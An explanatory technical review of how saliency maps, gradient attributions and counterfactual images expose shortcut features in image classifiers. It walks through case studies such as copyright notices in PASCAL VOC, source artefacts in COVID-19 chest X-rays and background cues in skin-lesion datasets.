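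*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the most direct theoretical argument for the expectation. It divides each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the label. Its theorem states that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely on the signal. As stated, the theorem does not account for suppressors, features that the best classifier uses even though they are independent of the label. It also allows gradients on a black corner that predicts the label, because such a corner counts as signal.

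Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on digit images with an added letter "A" unrelated to the label. An ordinary ResNet18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks with increasing robustness and compared their gradients with the direction that would make an image more typical of its class, which they estimated with a diffusion model (a type of image generator). The similarity peaked at moderate robustness, beyond which it declined and accuracy fell sharply. Making an image more typical of its class can also change the background, so this comparison is a better measure of how natural a gradient looks than of whether it stays on the object.

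Robust training should therefore affect some artefacts more than others. In their ImageNet experiments, Tsipras and colleagues let the algorithm change each pixel by up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 brightness levels. That is enough to erase a half-level difference caused by a warm camera sensor, so the network could no longer benefit from using it. A black corner differs from pale skin by about 200 levels, over 150 times the limit, so an adversarially trained network could still rely on the corner. Its gradients would probably show this reliance more clearly than an ordinary network's.

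Even the most robust networks don't classify images as people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates, for 18 networks, the dimension of the set of inputs that each network assigns to a class. This dimension is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary without leaving the class. It was lower for more robust networks, but even highly robust ones assigned a vastly larger range of images to a class than people would. The most robust networks approached the human dimension only for the classes where their own dimension was lowest. A network's gradient can therefore follow the object even when the network assigns many images to that object's class that people would not.

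### An uninformative block that lights up anyway

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the expectation on BlockMNIST, a dataset where they knew which part of each image determines the class. Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other is a null block with the same square pattern in every image. The digit is at the top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

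Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so they were relying on the digit. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients no longer highlighted the null block. They call the highlighting of the null block feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images.

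A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the clue $y = \pm 1$ appears in one of two positions and the other position contains 0. The classifier $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ is always right, because it always has the same sign as $y$. For the image $(1, 0)$, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is $(-0.5, -0.5)$, so half of the squared change falls on the empty position. With five possible positions, 80% of it falls on empty positions. The classifier would respond to a clue in any of these positions, but setting them to zero in this image changes nothing because they are already zero.

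Shah and colleagues found this behaviour in a similar dataset, where the clue could appear in five positions and never appeared in five others. Ordinary networks with one hidden layer had equal gradients at all five possible positions. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 per position highlighted only the one that held the clue. The simple sum couldn't have withstood such changes, because five shifts of 0.35 total 1.75, which outweighs the clue. A network can withstand them by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35. The gradient at an empty position is then zero, and the smallest change falls entirely on the object. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in larger networks.

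Other explanation methods have the same problem as gradients. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score back through the network layer by layer) all highlighted the null block for ordinary networks, but none did for robust networks.

Nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph, so Shah and colleagues kept either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixel values, set the rest to zero, and trained new networks on each version. If the gradients ranked pixels correctly, the networks trained on the highest-ranked values should have been more accurate. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, they were less accurate whenever less than about 40% of the values remained visible. Three other convolutional networks were tested with 20% visible. The accuracy with the highest-ranked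 values minus the accuracy with the lowest-ranked was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and roughly 15 after adversarial training. Mask leakage may exaggerate this contrast, because the highest-ranked pixels of an adversarially trained network tend to trace the object's outline, so a new network could recognise the shape from the mask alone.

### Counterfactual images from generative models

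A counterfactual method usually looks for an image $x$ that minimises the distance from the original $x^\star$ plus a penalty for missing the desired class $y'$:

$$\min_x\ r(x^\star, x) + \lambda\, \ell(f(x), y')$$

In this formula, $r$ measures distance, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Searching for an adversarial example means solving the same problem. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that the choice of $r$ determines whether the result is meaningful or adversarial. To exclude noise, many researchers search only among images that a generative model can produce. Such a model turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture, and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels.

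*Explaining the black-box smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator that takes a chest X-ray and a desired probability for a diagnosis. The generator is trained to produce realistic images that get the desired probability from the classifier, and to return the original image when given the original probability. Raising the probability in steps from 0 to 1 gives a series of images from "clearly absent" to "clearly present". For an X-ray the classifier had labeled positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the changes fell mostly in the lower part of the lung. The curved upper edge of the fluid, a standard sign of the condition, disappeared.

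When twelve radiology residents compared several kinds of explanation, only the counterfactual images significantly improved their understanding of the classifier's decisions over having no explanation. Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on clinically relevant features. They also point out that some earlier methods turn normal X-rays into abnormal ones without involving the classifier. Those images show how the two groups of X-rays differ, but the classifier may not use those differences.

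Diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, can produce more varied changes. One method that uses them, Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations, can turn a horse's coat into zebra stripes and keep the background the same, as its developers describe on the website Machine Learning for Science. The method favours small, realistic changes, but when they asked for a change to the class "bee", it added flowers and no bees. Many training pictures for that class contained flowers, so the classifier had apparently learned to rely on the surroundings and accept flowers without a bee.

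A generator doesn't completely remove the adversarial problem. Zaher and colleagues cite evidence that powerful generators can produce realistic images that still fool a classifier without showing the target class. Their method measures the distance between images by how much the internal features of adversarially trained networks change from one to the other. It takes a path of intermediate images from the original to a real example of the target class and shortens it as much as possible by this measure. It then pulls the endpoint back toward the original while the classifier still predicts the target class. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on three datasets. One possible weakness is that the final image could keep part of the real example's background, such as the dark corners of a melanoma image, even if the classifier ignores it.

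### When the method decides where the change falls

A sensible constraint on the X-ray generator can hide a shortcut in the classifier. Singla and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises changes to the shape of the anatomy and to foreign objects such as pacemakers, which keeps the images faithful to the patient. But if the classifier used a pacemaker as a clue, this term would push the generator strongly towards changing something else. A difference image that shows no change to the pacemaker is therefore weak evidence that the classifier does not use it.

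Black areas can disappear from the explanation in the same way. Near a given code $z$, a small change $\delta_z$ alters the image by approximately

$$\delta_x = J\,\delta_z$$

where each row of the matrix $J$ describes how one pixel responds to the code. If a generator always draws the corner black, the rows for the corner are zero and so is the change there, even if the classifier gives the corner a weight of 3 or 300. This could happen if someone trained the generator on images from a different source. Singla and colleagues note that generators of this kind also tend to omit small or uncommon details. A useful check is to ask the generator for an unchanged copy of the image and give the copy to the classifier. If the prediction shifts, the generator has altered something that matters.

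The opposite error is also possible. Dark corners and melanomas occur together in the skin-lesion collection, so a generator trained on it may add dark corners when it makes a lesion look more malignant. The corners would then stand out in the difference image even if the classifier did not use them.

Restricting changes to a chosen region can make the result more reassuring or more informative, depending on the region. If the method may edit only the object, every change will fall on the object. Allowing edits only in the empty area is a real test, because it measures how far that area would have to change to flip the answer. For a weighted sum, the smallest change within a region $R$ has a length of

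$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w_R \rVert}$$

where $w_R$ contains only the weights in that region. With a score of 1, the three object pixels from the earlier example need a change of length 0.29. A corner pixel with a weight of 0.5 would have to change by 2, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. With a weight of 3, it would only have to change by 0.33. For a deep network, the edits also have to be realistic, because invisible noise in the corner might be enough to flip the answer.

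### When an empty area is the right place

Even with a perfect classifier, some of the changes that would move an image to another class belong in empty areas. Turning a handwritten 3 into an 8 means adding ink to the blank space that helps make it a 3, and turning a healthy X-ray into one with a tumour means adding something to normal lung. Explanations of why an image does not belong to a class will therefore often mark places where a person sees nothing.

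The background can also be legitimate evidence. Srinivas and colleagues note that in datasets with many varied classes, every part of an image may carry information about the label. Their example is a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space. There, a plain black background would be a good reason to prefer "galaxy" to "cat". When the whole image is informative, we can't expect even the best classifier's gradients to single out the object.

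Whether such evidence is acceptable depends on the classifier's purpose and the conditions in which people will use it, so neither the smallest change nor a heatmap can settle the question. A program that sorts holiday photographs may reasonably use flowers as a sign of bees, but one that counts bees for an ecological survey should not.

### Measuring concentration

A common way to put a number on the expectation is to draw a mask around the object and calculate the share $C$ of the attribution that falls inside, as Zhou and colleagues did for their altered regions. The result means little without the share of the picture that the mask covers, $a$. If $C$ is 60%, the map is concentrated on an object that covers 30% of the picture but not on one that covers 60%. The ratio $C/a$ corrects for this, but it can't exceed $1/a$, so an object that fills 80% of the picture can never score above 1.25.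 Comparing the average score per pixel inside and outside the mask avoids that limit:

$$\frac{C/a}{(1-C)/(1-a)}$$

For the object that covers 30% of the picture, this gives 3.5, so a pixel on the object scores on average 3.5 times as much as a pixel elsewhere.

Different measures can give opposite impressions of the same map. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels. The object covers 200 pixels that score 3 each, a bright corner covers 10 that score 20 each, and the other 790 score 1 each.

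| Measure | Share on the object | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 38% | 20% |
| Squared scores | 27% | 20% |
| Highest-scoring 1% of pixels | 0% | 20% |

The object gets almost twice its share of the map by the first measure but no credit by the last. Shah and colleagues used a version of the last measure for BlockMNIST, counting how many of the highest-ranked pixels lay in the null block at several cutoffs, which is safer than choosing one. The null block made up half of the image, so an even spread would have put 50% of those pixels there. The share was much larger for ordinary networks than for robust ones, but since all of them relied on the digit, the difference reflects the gradients more than what the networks used.

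High concentration on the object doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since highlighting a watermark across an animal's body would also raise the score. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so a fixed bright spot at the centre of every map would score well on most datasets. One way to detect this is to recalculate the score with masks from other pictures. If it hardly drops, the map matches the object mostly because of the object's usual position.

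## Which dataset faults have been found this way?

Researchers have used heatmaps to find previously unnoticed faults in a widely used set of photographs, including a copyright notice on horse pictures and a strip of padding on aeroplane pictures. With chest X-rays and skin photographs, they usually first learned that something was wrong by hiding part of the image or testing the network on pictures from other sources, then used explanation methods such as heatmaps to look for the cause.

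### A copyright notice on horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network. It collects statistics about small patches of texture, for the whole picture and separate strips and quarters of it, and combines them in a weighted sum. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

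The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). As the method passes the class score back through the classifier, each unit $j$ divides its share of the score, $R_j$, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. If two units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit whose share is 6, they receive 4 and 2 of that share. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and its rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest on a copyright notice in the lower left corner.

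About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a notice, because they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without spotting this. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing the pictures. When they removed the notice from an example picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the notice to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the notice hardly changed the network's output, so this shortcut was specific to the older kind of classifier.

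Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for different areas of the picture, so it can easily give weight to a fixed corner. The network had already learned about similar animals, such as zebras, from ImageNet, and was last trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, so its training images may have included fewer of these notices.

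In the study, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a notice than in pictures without one, while the notice made little difference to the network. The study does not report accuracy on the whole test set with the notices removed, but four fifths of the horse pictures had no notice, so the notice can't account for the classifier's whole score. Other heatmaps marked hurdles and similar objects from riding competitions. For boats, the classifier relied mainly on the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

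### Sorting heatmaps automatically

People found the copyright notice by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only needs to inspect a few from each group:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size by adding up the scores within each cell of a grid. The researchers used 20 by 20 cells.
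3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most, and use the links to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
4. Check how clearly the clusters separate, then inspect the pictures in the unusual ones.

The third step uses spectral clustering. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a matrix with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal. The method calculates the eigenvalues of

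$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. If three heatmaps that mark the animal are all linked to one another, and two that mark the corner are linked only to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The two zeros correspond to the two groups. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now zero, but the large jump after the second value still suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such a jump, called an eigengap, in the eigenvalues of a rescaled version of $L$ that lets them compare classes of different sizes.

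SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the copyright notice, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the notice, which covers only a few pixels.

The horse result shows that SpRAy can find a fault that was already known. The aeroplane result is more impressive, because the researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without spotting the problem. This time the fault affected the neural network. SpRAy separated out a small cluster of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom edges.

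The researchers introduced these edges when they prepared the pictures. The network needed square images, so they shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the missing area by repeating the pixels at the border. They then cut out a square 227 pixels wide. A 4:3 photograph would shrink to 256 by 192 pixels and need 64 extra rows. If the square were cut from the centre, about 35 of these rows would remain, or 15% of the final image. Aeroplane photographs often have plain sky at the edge, so their padding was a smooth blue strip. In a picture of a street, the padding would be stripes of different colours. Processing all the pictures in the same way can therefore give the classes different borders, if it copies or enlarges something that already differed between them.

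To confirm that the network used the padding, the researchers made the pictures square in other ways. Filling the extra area with random noise lowered the aeroplane score most. A random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue less still. Mirroring or cropping the picture also lowered the score, on average, compared with repeating the border pixels. In pictures without an aeroplane, a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. This effect was stronger in about 3,800 wide pictures, where the padding was at the top and bottom, than in about 900 upright ones, where it was at the sides. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have sky above and below the aeroplane, which would explain the difference.

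These are changes in the score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues do not say how many predictions the changes reversed. The network's average precision for aeroplanes was 88.1%, and most of the positive relevance still fell on the aeroplanes. They conclude that the network did not mainly depend on the border, but warn that the network could raise false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

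SpRAy is best at finding a shortcut that affects part of a class and appears in a consistent place. If every picture in a class had the same black frame, all the heatmaps might mark it and form a single cluster, so the frame wouldn't stand out. Because SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, a mark that appeared in a different place each time could also scatter across the clusters. SpRAy can also miss features that the heatmaps fail to mark. Under the simplest LRP rules, a pixel with an input value of zero contributes nothing to the next layer and gets no relevance, so a black border could go unnoticed for the same reasons as with gradient times input.

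### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few X-rays of infected patients were publicly available. Many researchers took them from one online repository and added X-rays of other people from older datasets. A network could then do well by recognising the source of an image. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a study by Narin and colleagues that reported 98% accuracy with 50 images of COVID-19 and 50 of healthy people. The healthy images came from a collection of children's X-rays, so the network may have learned to recognise children.

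Maguolo and Nanni put a black square over the middle of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which dataset the X-ray came from. They did not use heatmaps. The X-rays came from four sources: the NIH collection, the large CheXpert dataset, the children's X-rays from the website Kaggle, and 144 images from the COVID-19 repository. In the main version, the shorter side of each X-ray was 360 pixels and the black square was 300 pixels wide, so it would hide 69% of a square X-ray and leave a frame 30 pixels wide.

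The proportions of the X-rays could still give the source away, and the CheXpert images had noticeably strong contrast. The researchers therefore ran another version with a smaller black square, in which they evened out the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions. These are the AUCs for telling each pair of datasets apart:

| Datasets | Large black square | Smaller square, adjusted images |
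|---|---|---|
| NIH and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| NIH and Kaggle | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CheXpert and Kaggle | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| NIH and COVID-19 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| CheXpert and COVID-19 | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| Kaggle and COVID-19 | 0.993 | 0.974 |

For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for a network that distinguished pneumonia from healthy lungs in the NIH collection. Despite the high AUCs for COVID-19, AlexNet assigned only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images to the right source with the large square, but it rarely mistook images from the other datasets for COVID-19 ones. Doctors all over the world uploaded images to the COVID-19 repository, so its images probably look less alike than those in the other datasets.

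To test a possible remedy, the researchers then trained AlexNet to separate the COVID-19 images from two of the three other datasets, and tested it on new COVID-19 images and the third. Their description implies that the lungs were again hidden, in which case a fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5. When they kept all the images from one doctor together, the AUC was 0.68 with NIH as the third dataset, 0.62 with CheXpert and 0.36 with Kaggle. The Kaggle result is worse than guessing because the network had learned to recognise the other two datasets, and Kaggle's X-rays of children look like neither, so it labelled nearly every image "COVID-19".

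The experiment proves that the outer part of the X-ray identifies the source but, like a blank-crop test, it does not prove that a diagnostic network uses that information. *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (2021) comes closer to the diagnostic task. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 2% when the network saw only the lungs. When it saw everything except the lungs, accuracy barely changed, and some networks were more accurate than with the lungs alone. This masking test revealed the problem, and Grad-CAM maps then only suggested where to look by highlighting areas that might contain traces of the source.

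In *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-Ray Images* (2020), Grad-CAM maps highlighted the corners of the images and the area around the diaphragm. The paper suggests that the corners were highlighted partly because text was stamped there. That is plausible, but a Grad-CAM map is too coarse to confirm it. Erasing the text and measuring the change in the prediction would be a better test.

### Testing the network at other hospitals

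*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), the University of Washington study mentioned earlier for its X-ray heatmaps, gives the most complete account of a COVID-19 shortcut. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, on 408 COVID-19 X-rays from an online repository and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH collection. They also built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 older X-rays from a single hospital. The network performed well on new images from the sources it had trained on, but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. The same happened when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset, although both parts of the Spanish dataset came from the same region and research team.

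This drop showed that the network didn't generalise, but not why. The researchers ruled out some explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. It also persisted when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the difference in how the datasets defined a positive case was not the main cause.

They then made heatmaps with expected gradients. The maps highlighted the outline of the heart as well as the areas already mentioned, such as the left-right markers and the image corners. The style of the markers and the position of the patient differed between the COVID-19 and NIH images. In the COVID-19 images, the shoulders tended to reach the top edge, while in the NIH images they were slightly lower.

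To look for further differences, DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of image generators to turn COVID-19 X-rays into negative ones and the reverse. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. Because the generators were trained without the classifier, it might not have used any of the features they changed. To check, the researchers gave it the altered images, and it reliably changed its answer. The changes therefore included features the classifier used, though this test doesn't separate the effect of the borders from that of the lungs.

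Editing individual features gave stronger evidence. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one and measured the change in the log-odds of COVID-19. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the upper corners. As a control, they replaced random patches of the same size 1,000 times.

| Change | Change in log-odds | Change in odds | Random patches with a stronger effect |
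|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the COVID-19 image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders move to the upper corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column is calculated from the reported p-values, which the researchers computed as $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $r$ is the number of random patches, out of $n$, that had a stronger effect. This control matters because any pasted patch makes an X-ray look unfamiliar. The numbers come from individual examples, so they show that the network can respond strongly to markers and position, but not how often this determines a diagnosis.

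DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that work on both datasets. For example, their networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either was related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could use it without a drop in performance. This is a good reason not to rely on outside testing alone. However, the study doesn't measure how much these clues contributed, so the claim about a minority is an estimate.

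Maguolo and Nanni suggested looking for a second dataset that resembled the COVID-19 repository. The Spanish results suggest this may not be enough, since even sources from the same region can differ in equipment, processing and when the X-rays were taken.

Later networks may have similar problems. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) examined correct COVID-19 predictions on X-rays from hospitals in Leeds. Grad-CAM maps consistently marked clinically relevant areas, such as the lower lungs, but more detailed gradient maps also marked heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because gradient maps favour sharp edges. The breathing tubes might also be related to how ill the patient was, which could make them useful for prediction on this dataset but poor for screening new arrivals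 at a hospital.

### Skin photographs with the lesion covered

A masking test also raised concerns about skin-cancer datasets. Bissoto and colleagues had earlier covered the lesion with a black box and found that networks could still predict whether it was malignant. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. They trained on images from the ISIC archive, a large public collection, and tested on new ISIC images and on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. The table gives AUCs averaged over ten runs.

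| What is covered | ISIC, original background | ISIC, averaged background | Atlas, original background | Atlas, averaged background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| The lesion only | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| A box around the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| A box over at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

The network kept 58% of its advantage over guessing on the ISIC images (0.211 out of 0.363) with at least 70% of the image hidden. Bissoto and colleagues call this kind of result shocking and take it as evidence that the networks learn from the background.

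The columns for the averaged background suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With the lesion covered and the same background in every image, almost nothing can vary except the covering. The AUC was still 0.727 when the black area followed the outline of the lesion, 0.670 for a box around it and 0.598 for the largest boxes. It fell as the covering revealed less about the lesion's size and shape, so the network was most likely using that information, which is a form of mask leakage. Size and an irregular outline are relevant to the task, so a network that uses them is not relying on an empty region.

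Restoring the original background raised the AUC by about 0.10 for the box around the lesion and 0.11 for the largest boxes. These gains are better evidence that the background contains useful information. Some of that information may be medically legitimate, such as sun damage on the surrounding skin. When nothing was covered, the original background added only 0.048, perhaps because the lesion already provided most of the same information.

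To find out what the networks might be using, the researchers labelled 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin. Networks could learn to detect all seven, even with 90% of the pixels hidden, but no artefact correlated more than modestly with malignancy.

The result for dark corners differs from that in the collection Pewton and Yap used, where dark corners and melanoma had a correlation of about 0.34, calculated from their counts. An artefact's importance can therefore vary between collections of the same kind of photograph, depending on how researchers selected the photographs. Pewton and Yap's heatmap only illustrated this artefact, since dark corners are visible to the eye and earlier researchers had discussed them.

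Dermatologists mark skin lesions with ink to identify them, often before removing them. If they mark suspicious lesions more often than others, the ink can become a clue to melanoma. Bissoto and colleagues cite work by Winkler and colleagues in which ink marks affected how well networks recognised melanomas.

Several weak clues may also predict the diagnosis better together than any one does alone. If seven artefacts each agreed with the diagnosis in 60% of images and their errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be right 71% of the time. Real artefacts aren't independent (gel borders and gel bubbles come from the same gel, for instance), so the gain would be smaller. Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that subtle differences in equipment or procedure, which people cannot see, are mainly responsible. Their evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither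 would a heatmap that only highlighted the skin around the lesion.

### Auditing a closed network in words

All these investigations required the images, the network's internal values or both. Many commercial classifiers return only a list of probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, present a method for auditing such a classifier without its training data. It searches for a written description of the pictures that the classifier associates with a class. At step $t$, an image generator $G$ turns the description $p_t$ into a picture, and the classifier $\phi$ returns the probability of the chosen class $j$:

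$$s_t = \phi\big(G(p_t)\big)_j$$

The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones. One language model then suggests how to change the description, and another rewrites it. If the probability is very low, the models try a different subject or setting, and if it is already high, they make small changes. The program also makes a separate picture for each important word in the successful descriptions and keeps the five highest-scoring words.

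Carnemolla and colleagues tested two public networks as if they were closed. For "snorkel", ResNet-50 responded to water, waves and sea animals. For "space bar", a vision transformer responded to scenes of people typing, even when the key was not visible. These associations would be easy to miss in a heatmap for a single picture, because they concern the kind of scene rather than one location. The evidence is still mostly examples. In the standard experiments, a description counted as successful once the class reached a probability of 1%, ten times an even share among 1,000 classes but far from a confident prediction.

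The researchers also applied the method to Waterbirds, a dataset built to link each type of bird to a background. Starting from "a picture of a bird", the program generated pictures that the classifier confidently assigned to each class, and another model described them. Typical descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The method therefore found a known fault without being given the training images.

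These words could also come from the image generator, which is likely to put a duck on a lake even if the description mentions only the duck. "Water" could then appear often whether or not the classifier used it. Comparing the classifier's scores for the same duck on water and on grass would help show whether it did.

To check whether the words were useful, Carnemolla and colleagues used them to identify training pictures in which the bird and background did not match, then retrained the classifier to do better on its weakest group. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% achieved with the correct group labels. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.0%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.0%. The improvement supports the descriptions, but this step requires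 the training pictures and a network to retrain, so someone who can only query a closed classifier could not repeat it.

The method is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, and the limit is 1,000 steps, so a single class can take just over four hours. More importantly for empty regions, the search works only for features that a language model can name and an image generator can draw. It struggled with "howler monkey", where the researchers suspect that the classifier used fine textures in the foliage. It might find a black border, but it almost certainly would not find a background that is half a brightness level lighter in one class than in another.

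## How do you confirm the fault and repair it?

A bright patch on an empty area can come from the dataset, the network or the heatmap method. No single test separates these causes, but five together usually can. Repairs are less dependable. Some work well when the fault is simple and its location is known, but several have failed on real medical images.

### Five tests on an invented dataset

In this invented example, two greenhouses photograph tomato leaves, and a network is trained to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones. Only greenhouse A's camera leaves a black strip down the right-hand side, covering 10% of the picture. Greenhouse A supplied 80% of the diseased leaves and 20% of the healthy ones. There are 4,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures, and half of each set shows diseased leaves. The network classifies 91.4% of the test pictures correctly, but the gradient map for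 one diseased leaf is brightest on the strip.

The easiest test is to repeat the explanation with a method that has different weaknesses, such as occlusion with a fill value other than black. When the developer covers the strip with the same part of a picture from greenhouse B, the score for "diseased" falls from 0.94 to 0.55. Covering the left-hand edge in the same way lowers it only to 0.93. These results make an error peculiar to gradient maps unlikely. If the score had stayed at 0.94, the map might have been wrong, or the network might have had enough other clues in that picture to keep the score high.

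One picture could still be an exception, so the developer next averages the maps by class and by source:

| Test pictures (invented) | Number | Classified correctly | Average share of the map on the right-hand strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, greenhouse A | 400 | 392 (98%) | 34% |
| Healthy, greenhouse A | 100 | 64 (64%) | 31% |
| Diseased, greenhouse B | 100 | 70 (70%) | 9% |
| Healthy, greenhouse B | 400 | 388 (97%) | 10% |

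Separating the results by greenhouse shows that the strip's share depends on the source. Averaging by class alone would hide this, because the share would be 29% for diseased leaves and 14% for healthy ones, which looks like a response to disease. A similar share in all four groups would point to padding or another effect of the architecture, and a high share in a single picture would suggest memorisation.

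Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, averaged maps by class on real photographs. They used a separate program to draw boxes around objects, then measured how much of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the best-matching box. For a network trained on nine classes, the average was 28% for snowboards and between 59% and 85% for the other classes. The snowboard maps were brightest on the sky, although the network classified 82% of the snowboard pictures correctly. These shares need the correction for area described earlier, since a snowboard may fill only a small part of the picture. A high share also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the network recognised only 23% of camels despite their average share of 74%.

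When Szandała and Maciejewski applied the method to all the ImageNet classes, many of the lowest scores were false alarms. Valleys and seashores have no single object to box, and the box-drawing program could not recognize some of the other objects. But the low score for the black-and-gold garden spider did reveal a fault. Only 11% of the map fell inside the box, and most of the rest covered the web. When they pasted a deer's head onto a picture of a web, the network classified the result as a garden spider.

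Region exchange makes this kind of edit systematic. The developer swaps the suspect region between pictures of different classes and counts the changed predictions. In the leaf dataset, the 400 diseased leaves from greenhouse A are paired with the 400 healthy leaves from greenhouse B, and each pair swaps right-hand strips. Correct answers fall from 392 to 284 for the diseased leaves and from 388 to 262 for the healthy ones, so at least 234 of the 800 predictions (29%) have changed. Swapping the left-hand strips, which also leaves a visible seam, changes only 12 predictions (1.5%). The network's output therefore depends on the right-hand strip, whatever the heatmaps look like. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this effect, since both classes contained black strips during training.

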